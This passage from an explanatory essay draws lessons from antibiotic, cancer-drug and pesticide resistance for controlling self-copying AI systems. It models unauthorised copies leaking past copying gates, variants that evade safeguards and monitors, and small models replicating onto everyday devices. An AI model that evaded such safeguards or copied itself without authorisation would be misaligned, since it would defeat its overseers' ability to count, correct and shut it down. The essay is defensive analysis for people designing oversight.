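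Patients also catch resistant strains from each other, which accounts for up to 99% of drug-resistant tuberculosis infections. Chloroquine stopped working against malaria across Africa because the descendants of a single resistant parasite spread there from Asia. Aggressive treatment cannot prevent mutations that have already happened in someone else. Read and his co-authors still favour it for HIV, which mutates so readily that new resistance is a major threat to each patient.

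### Competitive release

The advantage that heavy treatment gives to resistant strains comes largely from the removal of their competitors. Biologists call this competitive release. The logistic formula, a standard model of growth in a limited space, shows how large the effect can be:

growth rate = r × (1 − N / K)

Here r is the strain's maximum growth rate, N is the total number of bacteria of all strains, and K is the capacity, the number the patient's body can support. The bracket is the unused share of capacity. If a susceptible strain keeps the body 90% full, a resistant strain grows at a tenth of its maximum rate. Once a drug clears the susceptible strain, the resistant one grows at nearly its maximum rate.

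Suppose the capacity is ten billion bacteria, and 1,000 resistant ones could at most double every day. If the population stays at 90% of capacity, the resistant bacteria increase by 10% a day and number about 2,600 after ten days. If a drug removes the susceptible bacteria on the first day, the resistant ones number about a million after ten days, because the drug has made room for them.

Experiments on mice with malaria show the same pattern. Read and colleagues describe infections that began with a million susceptible parasites and ten resistant ones. In untreated mice, the resistant strain produced almost none of the parasite forms that infect mosquitoes. After four days of treatment, it multiplied and dominated the infection. Human infections can contain more than 15 strains, some making up less than 1% of the parasites. If one of these rare strains were resistant, heavy treatment could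 make it more than 100 times as successful at spreading to other people.

### Why half a dose can be the worst choice

A larger dose therefore has two opposite effects. It reduces the number of resistant mutants that arise, but gives each one a better chance of taking over. Day and Read (2016) combine these effects in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* They write the chance that resistance emerges in a patient as

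1 − exp(−H)

For mutants that arise during treatment, H is roughly the expected number of mutants multiplied by the chance that each one takes hold. The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern in Day and Read's model.

| Dose | Expected mutants | Chance that each takes hold | Chance of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1% | 1% |
| Lowest effective dose | 0.8 | 5% | 4% |
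| Half-strength dose | 0.5 | 40% | 18% |
| Highest safe dose | 0.1 | 90% | 9% |
| Dose that kills even resistant bacteria | 0 | 0% | 0% |

As the dose increases, the chance of resistance rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Half-strength treatment is the worst choice here because it leaves enough susceptible bacteria to produce mutants but too few to hold those mutants back. Day and Read call this pattern arguably the most robust finding in the experimental literature on dose and resistance.

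The best dose is then either the lowest that restores health or the highest that the patient can tolerate. In the table it is the lowest. But if the highest safe dose reduced the expected number of mutants to 0.02, the chance of resistance would be only about 2%, and that dose would be better. The highest safe dose looks much worse if three resistant bacteria are already present at the start. On the table's figures, the chance that at least one takes hold is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, at the highest safe dose, and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, at the lowest effective dose.

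In Day and Read's simulations, changing only the resistant strain's sensitivity to the drug changed which dose was best. The highest safe dose was best when it partly suppressed the resistant strain, but the lowest dose was best when no safe dose had much effect on that strain. In the second case, high doses led to fewer outbreaks of resistant bacteria, but much larger ones.

Doctors often use an intermediate dose to be sure of curing patients without poisoning them. Day and Read worry that this caution speeds up resistance. They want trials of the lowest effective doses, and note that shorter courses of antibiotics have already done as well as long ones in many randomised trials. Their proposal is for research and doesn't justify patients reducing their own doses.

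Competitive release can also be an argument for using more drugs. *Towards modeling phage therapy* examines treatment with viruses that kill bacteria. In its simulations, a more infectious first set of viruses freed resistant bacteria from competition sooner, so the paper recommends giving a varied mixture all at once, as in combination therapy. Leaving competitors in place makes most sense when no available combination can kill the resistant strain.

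### When does containment work?

Doctors could instead use just enough of a drug to keep an infection or tumour at a level that the patient can bear. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) call this containment, and in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* they work out when it delays failure for longer than heavy treatment does. In their model, each susceptible cell takes up room that a resistant cell could use, but may also produce resistant offspring. If resistance has no fitness cost, the susceptible cells do more good than harm when

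R > ε × (K − P)

Here R is the number of resistant cells already present, ε is the fraction of new susceptible cells that become resistant, K is the capacity and P is the largest total number of cells the patient can tolerate. If K is ten billion, P is five billion and ε is one in a million, the threshold is 5,000 resistant cells. Containment is better when R is above the threshold, but when R is below it, containment speeds up resistance at first and may or may not make up the lost time later.

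If the patient can tolerate 80% of the number of cells at which resistant cells would stop growing on their own, containment can delay failure more than 2.5 times as long. But if the tolerable number is very low, containment makes a bad prognosis worse. In bacterial meningitis, for example, no number of bacteria is acceptable.

A laboratory test supports the importance of crowding. Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, grew resistant *E. coli* either alone or with nine times as many susceptible cells. A computer adjusted the antibiotic to hold the mixed culture at a set density and gave both cultures the same amount. The resistant cells alone passed the density limit in six to nine hours, while nearly all the mixed cultures stayed below it throughout the experiment, which lasted more than 18 hours. When the researchers halved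 the limit and used fewer susceptible cells, there were too few to compete seriously, and both kinds of culture passed the limit at about the same time.

### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

The best-known medical use of containment is adaptive therapy, which stops cancer treatment while many susceptible cells remain. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) report a small trial in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*. Abiraterone blocks the production of testosterone, which many prostate cancers need to grow. Men in the trial took it until their blood level of PSA, a protein that indicates how much cancer is present, fell by more than half. They then stopped until their PSA returned to its original level, and started again.

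The 17 men on adaptive therapy went a median of 33.5 months before their cancer progressed, compared with 14.3 months for the 16 men who took the drug continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with continuous treatment. The men on adaptive therapy were off the drug for an average of 46% of their time in the trial, and four were still cycling on and off it without progression after more than four years.

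These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the trial was small and was not randomized. The researchers drew the comparison group from the same hospital's records, choosing men who met the entry requirements but had opted for standard treatment. The two groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades, but may have differed in ways that affected both their choice of treatment and their survival. A critic had already questioned the analysis and reporting of earlier results, which the team defended in *Response to Mistry* (2021).

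Earlier randomised trials of intermittent hormone treatment for prostate cancer found no advantage over continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trials' design, in which patients first had eight months of continuous treatment. In simulations, that nearly wiped out the susceptible cells. Their explanation is plausible, but they also developed the therapy they are defending.

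A larger randomised trial, ANZadapt, should provide a better test. The trial-register entry *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer* gives an estimated 168 participants at 19 sites, and ANZUP, a cancer trials group in Australia and New Zealand, lists it as in follow-up. Results from another trial, A-DREAM, came out in May 2026. CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026) reports that 45 of 78 men who stopped hormone treatment after responding well remained free of treatment for 18 months. This suggests some patients can safely take a long break, but the trial didn't test whether susceptible cells hold back resistant ones.

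### Refuges for susceptible insects

Farmers use surviving susceptible insects in a different way. They plant Bt crops that produce a very high dose of toxin beside a refuge of ordinary plants where susceptible insects can live. These insects protect the crop mainly by mating with resistant ones.

Each insect has two copies of the gene that determines resistance. Alphey and Bonsall (2017) explain in *Genetics-based methods for agricultural insect pest management* that the dose should be high enough to kill insects with only one resistant copy. An insect then needs two resistant copies to survive, so resistance is effectively recessive. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant and the insects mate at random, only one insect in a million has two. Among 100 million insects on the Bt crop, about 100 survive. If the refuge produces a million susceptible insects, nearly all of the 100 survivors will mate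 with a susceptible insect. Their offspring inherit only one resistant copy, so they die on the Bt crop.

A weaker toxin could ruin this arrangement. About one insect in 500 has a single copy of the resistance gene, so a dose too weak to kill these insects would leave 200,000 survivors instead of 100. As with some drugs, a moderate dose can promote resistance more than either a high dose or none.

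Zhou, Alphey and colleagues (2018) list the requirements in *Combining the high-dose/refuge strategy and self-limiting transgenic insects in resistance management*. Resistance has to be rare at the start and effectively recessive, and the insects have to move and mate freely between crop and refuge. They trace recent failures largely to doses that were too low, resistance that was not recessive, or farmers who planted no refuge.

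Resistance varies widely between pests. In surveys that Afzal and colleagues review, some American populations of fall armyworm, a maize pest, withstood 7,717 times the usual lethal concentration of the toxin Cry1F. In China, the most resistant pink bollworm population in the review withstood about 15 times the usual lethal concentration of a different toxin, Cry1Ac. Alphey and Bonsall report that some Bt crops have given cotton bollworm only a moderate dose of toxin, which may help to explain its very high resistance in Pakistan.

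No one has tested refuges in a multi-year randomised field experiment, according to Huijben and colleagues. The best evidence comes from comparing large farming areas. Resistance appeared much later, or not at all, where farmers used high doses and refuges. The differences were large enough to make this evidence reasonably strong, but areas with refuges may also have differed in other ways.

### Why AI variants have no refuge

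Refuges don't transfer to AI, because AI variants don't mate. When an agent that can evade a safeguard copies itself, both copies inherit the whole ability, and harmless agents can't dilute it. If each evader leaves two copies per generation, a single evader becomes 1,024 after ten generations, however many harmless agents there are, as long as there is room for all of them.

Developers can combine two models by averaging their weights, which is somewhat like mating. But for a refuge to work, evading variants would have to merge at random with harmless ones throughout the population, and merging would have to reliably remove the ability to evade. There is no reason to expect this in an open population of self-copying agents, and a developer who could arrange it could more easily delete the evading variants.

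Cancer is a closer comparison for AI variants, because tumour cells also reproduce mostly without sex. Containment requires only competition, so it could in principle work on them.

### Do AI variants hold each other back?

AI variants compete when there are fewer places than variants that could fill them. The simulated market had a fixed number of places, and a company with a fixed computing budget can likewise run only a limited number of variants. Variants can also compete for users. If a company withdraws a popular assistant because of a minor fault, the assistant's users may move to one with a more serious fault that nobody has tested for.

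Crowding can slow selection in software too, as it did in the simulation of self-copying cells described earlier. But software that has just begun to spread would be far from crowded. If 50 copies are running and 100,000 machines could host them, 99.95% of the capacity is unused, so leaving harmless copies in place would slow the dangerous ones by only 0.05%. In the *E. coli* experiment, too, there was no benefit at low density. Containment is therefore least useful at the start of an outbreak, when removing every variant is also easiest.

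Containment depends less than adaptive therapy on resistance putting an AI variant at a disadvantage, because a harmless variant occupies a place even if it competes no better than an evader. But the pauses in adaptive therapy, like rotation, work only if resistance becomes less common in the meantime. Suppose each round of treatment removes half of the susceptible variants and none of the resistant ones, and both then grow back equally fast. The odds of resistance double each round, so a resistant share of 1% becomes a majority after seven rounds.

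We don't know how much evading a safeguard hinders an AI variant in competition with others. It could even help the variant, as in the simulated market, where short answers saved money.

### Could tolerating a minor fault be safer?

Leaving variants with a known minor fault in place can be safer than removing only those variants, if the survivors fill the empty places. Suppose a company runs 100 variants. Ninety have a minor fault that a test can detect, nine have no fault, and one has a serious fault that the test misses. The company removes the 90 and fills their places with copies of the other ten in equal numbers. All 100 variants now pass the test, but ten of them have the serious fault instead of one.

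Leaving the 90 alone would have kept that number at one, at least for a while. But variants with a minor fault may develop the serious one, just as susceptible bacteria can become resistant. If one in 100 of them does so each time the company renews the population, about nine more will have the serious fault after ten rounds, and leaving the 90 in place will only have delayed the problem.

The company has a better option than either, because it can decide what fills the empty places. It could leave them empty or fill them all with one carefully checked variant, and the removals would then not help the serious fault spread. Doctors have only limited ways to control what fills the gaps, such as the faecal transplant, which puts other people's gut bacteria into a patient.

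A developer who holds every copy can also shut down the entire population, including variants that no test detects, and restart from a saved version. Most doctors have no equivalent option, and the dispute over dose arises because patients cannot survive a treatment strong enough to kill the resistant strain. Full replacement corresponds to the last row of the dose table, where nothing survives to benefit from the empty space. It interrupts the service, may discard useful improvements, and fails if the saved version already carries the fault. Still, in a breeder scenario, it is usually safer than containment.

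Containment is more relevant when copies are beyond the developer's reach, but several of its requirements are then hard to meet. Someone has to be able to hold the harmless population at a chosen size, and some amount of harm has to be acceptable. A few agents that waste computing time might be tolerable, but even a few that could help build a weapon would not be, because one success could be disastrous.

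Containment also depends on knowing how large the population is. In the prostate cancer trial, the researchers assumed that resistant and susceptible cells produce roughly equal amounts of PSA, so they treated the blood test as a measure of both. If an operator can count AI variants only with the safeguard that the dangerous ones evade, the count will omit those variants. The population would then appear stable and harmless while the evaders increased, so the operator would need a measure that doesn't depend on the safeguard, such as total computing use.

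## How can the copying and spread of AI systems be limited?

Slowing the spread of AI systems would help against any harmful variant, including one that every test misses. Hospitals use comparable measures, called infection control, to keep pathogens from reaching new patients. Hand washing removes resistant bacteria as well as susceptible ones, and a patient in a single room is less likely to pass on either. Vaccination also works on resistant strains, because immunity doesn't generally depend on which antibiotics a bacterium can survive.

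### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If R is 2, ten cases cause 20 more, and those cause 40. If R is 0.5, ten cases cause five, and the outbreak soon dies out. A measure that blocks a share s of transmission reduces R to R(1 − s), so the outbreak shrinks if

s > 1 − 1/R

A hospital has to block more than a third of transmission to control a strain with an R of 1.5, and more than two thirds if R is 3, so the same precautions can control one strain and fail against another. *Quantifying Type-Specific Reproduction Numbers for Nosocomial Pathogens* compared types of methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) in two linked intensive care units in London. A strain of the type that dominates in Asia appeared to spread more readily than the two types already common in Britain.

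For an AI lineage, R is the number of further working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. Suppose a copy tries two machines a day, succeeds on 10% of them and runs for 20 days. It makes 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4 copies. Defenders could bring R below one by finding copies in under five days, or by patching machines until fewer than 2.5% of attempts succeed. They could also reduce R to 0.5 by halving all three numbers. But selection favours copies that are harder to find, so R can rise again.

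### Search and destroy in Dutch hospitals

Dutch hospitals have fought MRSA since 1988 with a policy called search and destroy. They screen patients who are likely to carry it, such as people who have recently stayed in a foreign hospital, and isolate them until the results arrive. Patients and staff who carry the bacterium receive treatment to clear it, according to *Newly identified risk factors for MRSA carriage in The Netherlands*.

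MRSA is much rarer in the Netherlands than in most of Europe. *Complicated Carriage with Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* reports that it made up 16.4% of European *S. aureus* samples from blood in 2018, and gives a Dutch figure of 1.4%. MRSA is also rare outside Dutch hospitals. *Exploring the Barriers in the Uptake of the Dutch MRSA policy* estimates that 0.03% to 0.17% of the Dutch population carry MRSA in the nose, compared with 0.9% to 1.5% in the United States.

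Search and destroy is probably a major reason MRSA rates are low in the Netherlands, but the evidence is indirect. *Costs and Benefits Associated with the MRSA Search and Destroy Policy* cites a 2006 study that linked the policy to lower rates of MRSA inside and outside hospitals. The Dutch also encourage doctors to prescribe antibiotics sparingly, which gives MRSA less of an advantage, and it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing countries.

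Hetem, Bootsma and colleagues (2013), in *Transmissibility of Livestock-associated Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, measured transmission directly. Over six months, 62 Dutch hospitals recorded 141 initial cases and screened 2,101 patients and 7,260 staff who might have caught MRSA from them. Screening found 47 further cases, about one for every 200 people tested.

These counts allow a rough estimate of R. When R is below one, each initial case leads to an average of R + R² + R³ + …, or R / (1 − R), further cases. Forty of the initial patients carried strains associated with farm animals, and they led to three further cases, which gives an R of about 0.07. The other 101 led to 44, which gives an R of about 0.3. The estimate ignores cases that the screening missed, but the ratio between the two values is close to the result of Hetem and colleagues' fuller model, in which the livestock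 strains were 4.4 times less transmissible than the others.

Both values cover a single hospital stay. A patient who remained a carrier through four stays and infected 0.3 other people during each would infect 1.2 in total, so MRSA would slowly spread. Clearing the bacterium from carriers therefore matters as well as isolating them.

### Gates on copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose similar controls for AI. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they call for measures that "gate replication", so that an AI system could not copy itself freely. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds that a system would need a person's approval to deploy or host itself.

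Another proposal is to treat model variants as genetic material, by reviewing each variant and recording where it came from. This would include merges, which combine the weights of several models, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Like a plasmid, an adapter can carry a trait into a lineage where the trait never arose, so a developer who reviewed only complete models could miss it. Other proposals include licensing, staged releases, audits and routine tests that make deception a disadvantage.

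*Robot Evolution* (2021) suggests that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where operators could count them, limit how many were built each day, test each one before release and shut the whole process down. Software is harder to control this way because a program needs only a suitable computer to reproduce.

Even approved copying can cause trouble if each copy inherits all of its parent's permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, warn that budgets and voting power then multiply even though every agent passes its own check. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and has one vote in a group of agents' decisions. If it splits into ten copies with full permissions, they can spend $1,000 and cast ten votes. Under Zhu and Wang's framework, as Cadotte describes it, a split must divide the original authority, and an agent loses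 its authority when a successor replaces it. The ten copies would then share $100. If they also had to pay for their own computing, the budget would limit how many could run.

Rana and Singh want regulators to use the five checks for evolvability described earlier to decide which systems need controls of this kind. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, deployment settings and the reward models that score answers in training. Before release, a developer would also have to meet several conditions:

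- The agent cannot obtain cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision.
- It runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and independent logs record its riskiest actions.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that the developer can revoke.
- The agent passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance.

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but these are mostly yes-or-no rules. None sets a number, such as the highest R a regulator would accept or the largest tolerable share of unauthorised copies.

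Lineage records and release conditions of this kind are still proposals. Rana and Singh think current frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act, don't identify when an AI system becomes a population that can evolve. But tests for copying ability do exist, such as RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues to test whether a model can obtain resources, extract model weights, install itself on another computer and keep running there.

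Most experiments with self-improving agents run in sandboxes under human supervision, according to The Brighter Side of News. Cadotte reports that Anthropic aims to keep the R of unauthorised copies below one, and that a June 2026 roadmap from Google DeepMind covers populations of deployed agents and their descendants. These are individual companies' plans and don't bind anyone else.

### How a small leak adds up

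Cadotte's framework sets out what a developer would have to show before letting agents copy themselves. It draws on how a body controls its cells. A skin cell can divide many times, but its descendants never become part of the person's children, so a mutation in the skin ends with that person. AI developers could similarly let agents make temporary copies for a job, but start every new job from one checked version so that the copies' changes aren't passed on. Developers would have to limit the temporary copies too, because they could still do harm during a job, just as a tumour can kill the body without passing anything on to the next generation.

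A gate that usually works can still let out a large number of copies. Let H be the number of authorised agents and U the number of unauthorised ones. In each generation, an authorised agent leaves an average of a authorised successors and c unauthorised ones. An unauthorised copy leaves an average of b unauthorised successors before monitoring removes it. Then

Hₜ₊₁ = aHₜ

Uₜ₊₁ = bUₜ + cHₜ

Ecologists call this a source-sink model, because one population supplies another that would die out by itself. In generation s there are H₀aˢ authorised agents, and they add cH₀aˢ unauthorised copies to the next generation. Each batch then shrinks by a factor of b per generation. If there are no unauthorised copies at the start, adding up what is left of every batch gives

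Uₜ = cH₀(aᵗ⁻¹ + aᵗ⁻²b + … + bᵗ⁻¹) = cH₀(aᵗ − bᵗ) / (a − b)

Suppose 1,000 authorised agents grow by half each generation, so a is 1.5. Leakage adds one unauthorised copy for every 100 authorised agents, so c is 0.01, and each unauthorised copy leaves 0.5 successors. There are ten unauthorised copies after one generation, 20 after two and about 577 after ten, even though every unauthorised line is dying out. They make up about 1% of all agents after ten generations, because there are by then almost 58,000 authorised ones.

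The formula also shows which controls would help most.

| Change | Unauthorised copies after ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 577 |
| Each unauthorised copy leaves 0.25 successors | 461 |
| Unauthorised copies leave no successors | 384 |
| Half as much leakage | 288 |
| Authorised population stays at 1,000 | 20 |

Stricter removal of unauthorised copies does little, because two thirds of those in the tenth generation have only just leaked out. Stopping the authorised population from growing does far more, but leaves the developer with fewer agents.

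Dutch hospitals face a leak of this kind from farms. *Impact of livestock-associated MRSA in a hospital setting* reports that livestock strains account for about 40% of the MRSA samples in national surveillance. These strains spread poorly between patients, but new carriers keep arriving. In 2006 the Dutch guidelines added people in close contact with pigs or veal calves to the groups that hospitals screen. Screening protects other patients but doesn't reduce the supply from farms. It is also likely to create a lot of extra work in areas with many farms, even though these strains seldom cause severe infections.

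The total harm depends on how many copies leak out over time. If each copy makes b further copies on average, each leak produces 1 + b + b² + …, or 1 / (1 − b), copies including the leaked one. That is two copies when b is 0.5. The total number of copies therefore has a limit only if the total number of leaks does. Cadotte shows that the total can grow without limit even if leaks become rarer. For example, if ten copies leak in the first generation, five in the second, 3.3 in the third and 2.5 in the fourth, and the pattern continues, the number of leaks per generation approaches zero but their sum grows without limit.

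A developer who can't predict the whole process can still limit the average harm. If agents have at most N opportunities to copy, each leaks with a probability of at most ε, and each leak adds at most d to the harm, then the average harm from leaks is at most Nεd. With 10,000 opportunities, a leak rate of one in 1,000 and two days of clean-up work per leak, the limit is 20 days. A single run could be much worse, because we can conclude from the average alone only that the chance of needing 200 days or more is at most 10%.

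### A safety limit that expires

As in the earlier example of unauthorised copying, selection can raise the average leak rate without any agent changing. In Cadotte's version, 90% of the agents have a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy in a standard trial, and the other 10% have a 51% chance. The average is 6%, below a safety limit of 11%, but the leakier agents leave twice as many successors as the others.

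| Generation | Share of leakier agents | Average leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.060 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.101 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.164 |

The population passes inspection at the start and again after one generation, then fails at the second. The average reaches the limit when the leakier agents' share is

(0.11 − 0.01) / (0.51 − 0.01) = 20%

At that point the ratio of leakier to safer agents has risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If a leakier agent leaves r times as many successors as a safer one, this takes ln(2.25) / ln(r) generations. When r is 2, that is 1.17 generations, so the limit fails at generation two. When r is 1.1, it is 8.5 generations, so the limit fails at generation nine.

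An evaluator who could estimate r could therefore give a safety result an expiry date and inspect the population again before that date. If the estimate is too uncertain, the evaluator could apply the limit to every variant instead of to the average. A change in the mix of variants could then not break the limit, as long as the variants themselves stayed the same.

A defence can also speed up the change. Cadotte considers one that halves the copying of the safer agents but that the leakier ones evade. Without the defence, ten agents would produce an average of 4.8 unauthorised copies over eight generations. With it, they would produce 4.3 if the lost agents' places stayed empty, but 22.3 if there were still ten opportunities to copy in every generation. The result depends largely on what fills the empty places, as with the company that removed 90 variants with a minor fault.

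### Lineages that grow only together

Testing each lineage separately can miss another kind of growth. Suppose one lineage of agents is good at obtaining passwords but short of computing power, and another has computing power but few passwords. Each might die out alone and flourish beside the other. In Cadotte's model, the size of each lineage changes every generation by a factor of

0.75 + 0.75x / (1 + x)

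where x is the size of the other lineage, in units of, say, 100 agents. A lineage alone shrinks by a quarter each generation. Beside a partner of size 1, it grows by 12.5%. If both start at size 1, their combined size rises from 2 to about 19 after ten generations and 128 after fifteen, while either one alone would have shrunk to about 0.01.

Cadotte also simulated the effect with individual agents and random births. Lineages that started with 256 agents shrank to an average of about eight within twelve generations when alone. When two lineages could help each other, each grew to an average of about 5,000 agents, and both grew in all 32 runs.

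The combined total can mislead an inspector who stops checking too early. When one lineage starts at 1 and the other at 0.25, the total falls from 1.25 to 1.06 over seven generations, then rises to about 348,000 by generation 60.

These results show how a safety test can fail, but not how often it will. Cadotte acknowledges that current AI systems generally have only some of the features the framework assumes, and that nobody knows how to check its assumptions for large numbers of real agents. Developers should still test agents in the combinations and under the rule changes that a deployment will allow, because two copying rules that are safe separately can fail when a system alternates between them.

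### What would monitoring have to record?

Hospitals track resistance by testing bacteria from patients and calculating what share can survive each drug. The figures depend heavily on whom hospitals test and whether they count bacterial samples or people. In the Netherlands, 1.4% of *S. aureus* samples from blood are MRSA, but *Newly identified risk factors for MRSA carriage in The Netherlands* reports that only 0.12% of patients carried MRSA on admission to hospital in 2005–2007. The livestock strains' large share of the national samples may also be partly due to deliberate screening of farm workers. AI monitoring would be similarly biased if it examined only the agents that users had complained about.

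Hospitals also need to know which cases are related. Hetem and colleagues used a genetic test to identify strains, which helps show whether one patient could have infected another. A developer who finds the same fault in 50 agents similarly needs to know whether the faults are related. If all 50 agents descend from one faulty agent, stopping that lineage should remove the fault. If the fault arose separately in each, something in their training or environment is producing it, and removing the agents won't stop it from coming back.

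Combining Cadotte's list of what a developer should specify with Rana and Singh's lineage records suggests what monitoring would have to record for each agent:

- the agents, models and adapters it came from
- what it inherited and what has changed since
- who or what approved the copy
- where it runs and who controls the computing power
- which safeguards and copying rules applied to it
- how many successors it left, and when and why it stopped running

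A developer could use these records to calculate R for each lineage, count new leaks and check whether agents with a particular trait leave more successors. The records have to include agents that left no successors so that the developer can compare them with the successful lineages.

A register of authorised AI systems won't include unauthorised copies. Dutch hospitals look for carriers instead of waiting for them to report themselves, and AI monitoring would likewise have to include searches for unregistered copies. Unexplained computing use or network traffic could show where to search.

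### What if the weights are already public?

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that human control over the reproduction of AI systems has to be "absolute and complete". That is impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download. The cost of training doesn't prevent copying. Cadotte points out that a successor can use the finished weights without repeating the training. A developer can revoke a variant's signature, but a computer that never checks signatures can still run it.

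Recent experiments make limiting the spread of AI systems more urgent. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic with hardware like that in smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the warning concerns cheap, freely available models.

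No one could switch off such a program from a central point. It could copy its weights from device to device or download them again from a public site. If it downloaded them, the site's operators could at least slow its spread by removing the file. Zhou and Freeman think the number of copies might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would still grow about a thousandfold in a month, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices.

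The objection defeats any plan that requires the developer's permission for every copy, but it is much weaker against infection control. The Netherlands can't stop MRSA from arriving with patients from foreign hospitals or workers from farms, yet MRSA remains rare there. For AI copies, R depends on how many devices are vulnerable and how quickly their owners notice and remove the copies. People can change both after the weights are public.

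If people release self-copying programs at a steady rate, by accident or on purpose, the number of copies still levels off while R is below one, as it did for the rule-breakers described earlier. If R is above one, the number grows until the copies run out of machines.

Pushing R well below one is worthwhile because every extra copy is another chance for a variant that spreads better to arise. Cadotte cites a model of emerging diseases with a similar result. At an R of 0.5, each released program leads to two copies in all, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. If one copy in 10,000 acquires a change that raises its R above one, then the chance that 1,000 releases produce at least one such variant is 18% at an R of 0.5 and 63% at 0.9.

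Keeping R below one, like containment, is enough only where people can tolerate a few copies. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the HUN-REN centre is right that control has to be complete. Only the people who hold the weights have that control, and they lose it if they publish the weights or somebody steals them.

Müller and colleagues compare the spread of AI systems with COVID-19. Scientists knew before the pandemic how animal viruses could reach people, and stricter rules could have restricted those routes. Similarly, the most important time to test whether an AI model can copy itself is before anyone publishes its weights.

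## Who can be regulated when the threat itself cannot respond to rules?

People decide whether to test a model before publishing its weights, and laws and payments can influence that decision. Governments have managed antibiotic resistance this way since the 1940s, because the people who make, sell, prescribe and take antibiotics can obey laws and bacteria can't.

### From Fleming's warning to the Swann report

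At the end of his 1945 Nobel lecture on penicillin, Fleming warned that people might one day buy the drug in shops, take too little of it and make their bacteria resistant. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, written for the research group AI Impacts, explains that this forecast depended on several other predictions. At the time, doctors gave most penicillin by injection in hospitals, and one physician argued in 1944 that this made resistance less likely because patients couldn't treat themselves. Fleming expected the public to demand a form they could swallow, and one went on sale in 1951.

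In 1947 the British government asked Fleming and three other scientists whether it should restrict sales of penicillin. The health minister, Aneurin Bevan, told Parliament that they unanimously saw grave dangers in unrestricted sale, because small quantities taken over a long period could make bacteria resistant. One member objected that controlling a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was a novel step, but Parliament passed the Penicillin Act.

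Two years later, researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics make farm animals grow faster. The United States licensed feed containing antibiotics in 1951, and in 1953 Parliament changed the law to let British farmers use it too. Members knew about the risk of resistance, and one asked whether "we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". Stewart can't tell whether Parliament misjudged the risk or put short-term gains first. In 1969 the government-commissioned Swann report concluded that the feed was contributing to resistance and recommended a partial ban.

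Caution about penicillin became more expensive between 1947 and 1953, though the science of resistance had not changed. By 1953, banning penicillin in feed meant giving up cheaper food production, from which farmers elsewhere were already profiting.

The controls did not keep penicillin effective against *S. aureus*. By the late 1960s, more than 80% of infections were resistant to it, both in and outside hospitals. Resistance might have spread faster without the controls, but there is no comparison to show it.

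More recent results are also mixed. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) found that the British government had made progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports that resistance is still getting worse. Rules can change how people use antibiotics without quickly reducing resistance, which can persist after use falls, as it did with sulfonamides.

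### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Stewart finds some similarities between early work on antibiotic resistance and current work on the risks of advanced AI. Both problems were new, and both required people to predict several developments years ahead. Fleming warned of resistance at least 20 years before it became an urgent, widespread problem, which Stewart dates to the late 1960s. For AI, Stewart counts from 2006, the year of the first Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI.

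The differences mostly make AI look harder:

- Resistance grew gradually over decades, and AI risk may not.
- Scientists could study resistant bacteria in a laboratory, but nobody has been able to study a superhuman intelligence.
- The prediction of resistance relied on natural selection, a much better established theory than those behind concerns about advanced AI.
- Experts in the 1940s largely agreed that resistance was a problem. In a 2022 survey, 18% of machine learning researchers thought that aligning AI with human aims was either not a real problem or not an important one.

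Some of these differences shrink when the threat is a population of AI variants without goals. Natural selection is then the relevant theory, and researchers can run experiments, as they did with the simulated market and Avida.

But speed is a more serious problem for AI. Britain took 16 years to begin reversing its decision on animal feed, and Stewart thinks this was fast enough to avoid the worst outcome because resistance spread slowly. Software that doubled every few days would allow far less time. Britain also had less information than it could have had. Few people noticed Mary Barber's trials of restricted antibiotic use in a hospital, and Stewart found no study that measured resistance outside hospitals before 1957.

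### Who gains and who pays?

A farmer who gives antibiotics to healthy pigs gets all the extra meat, while everyone who may need the drug shares the harm from resistance. Economists call this a commons problem, which arises when many people use something that becomes less useful the more it is used, and each bears only a small part of the loss.

*Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes insects' susceptibility to the toxin in Bt crops as a shared resource. A farmer who plants no refuge saves money this year, but resistant insects spread to the neighbours' fields.

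Let b be what one farmer saves by skipping the refuge and c the total loss this causes, shared equally among n farmers. Skipping it pays for the farmer but harms the group when

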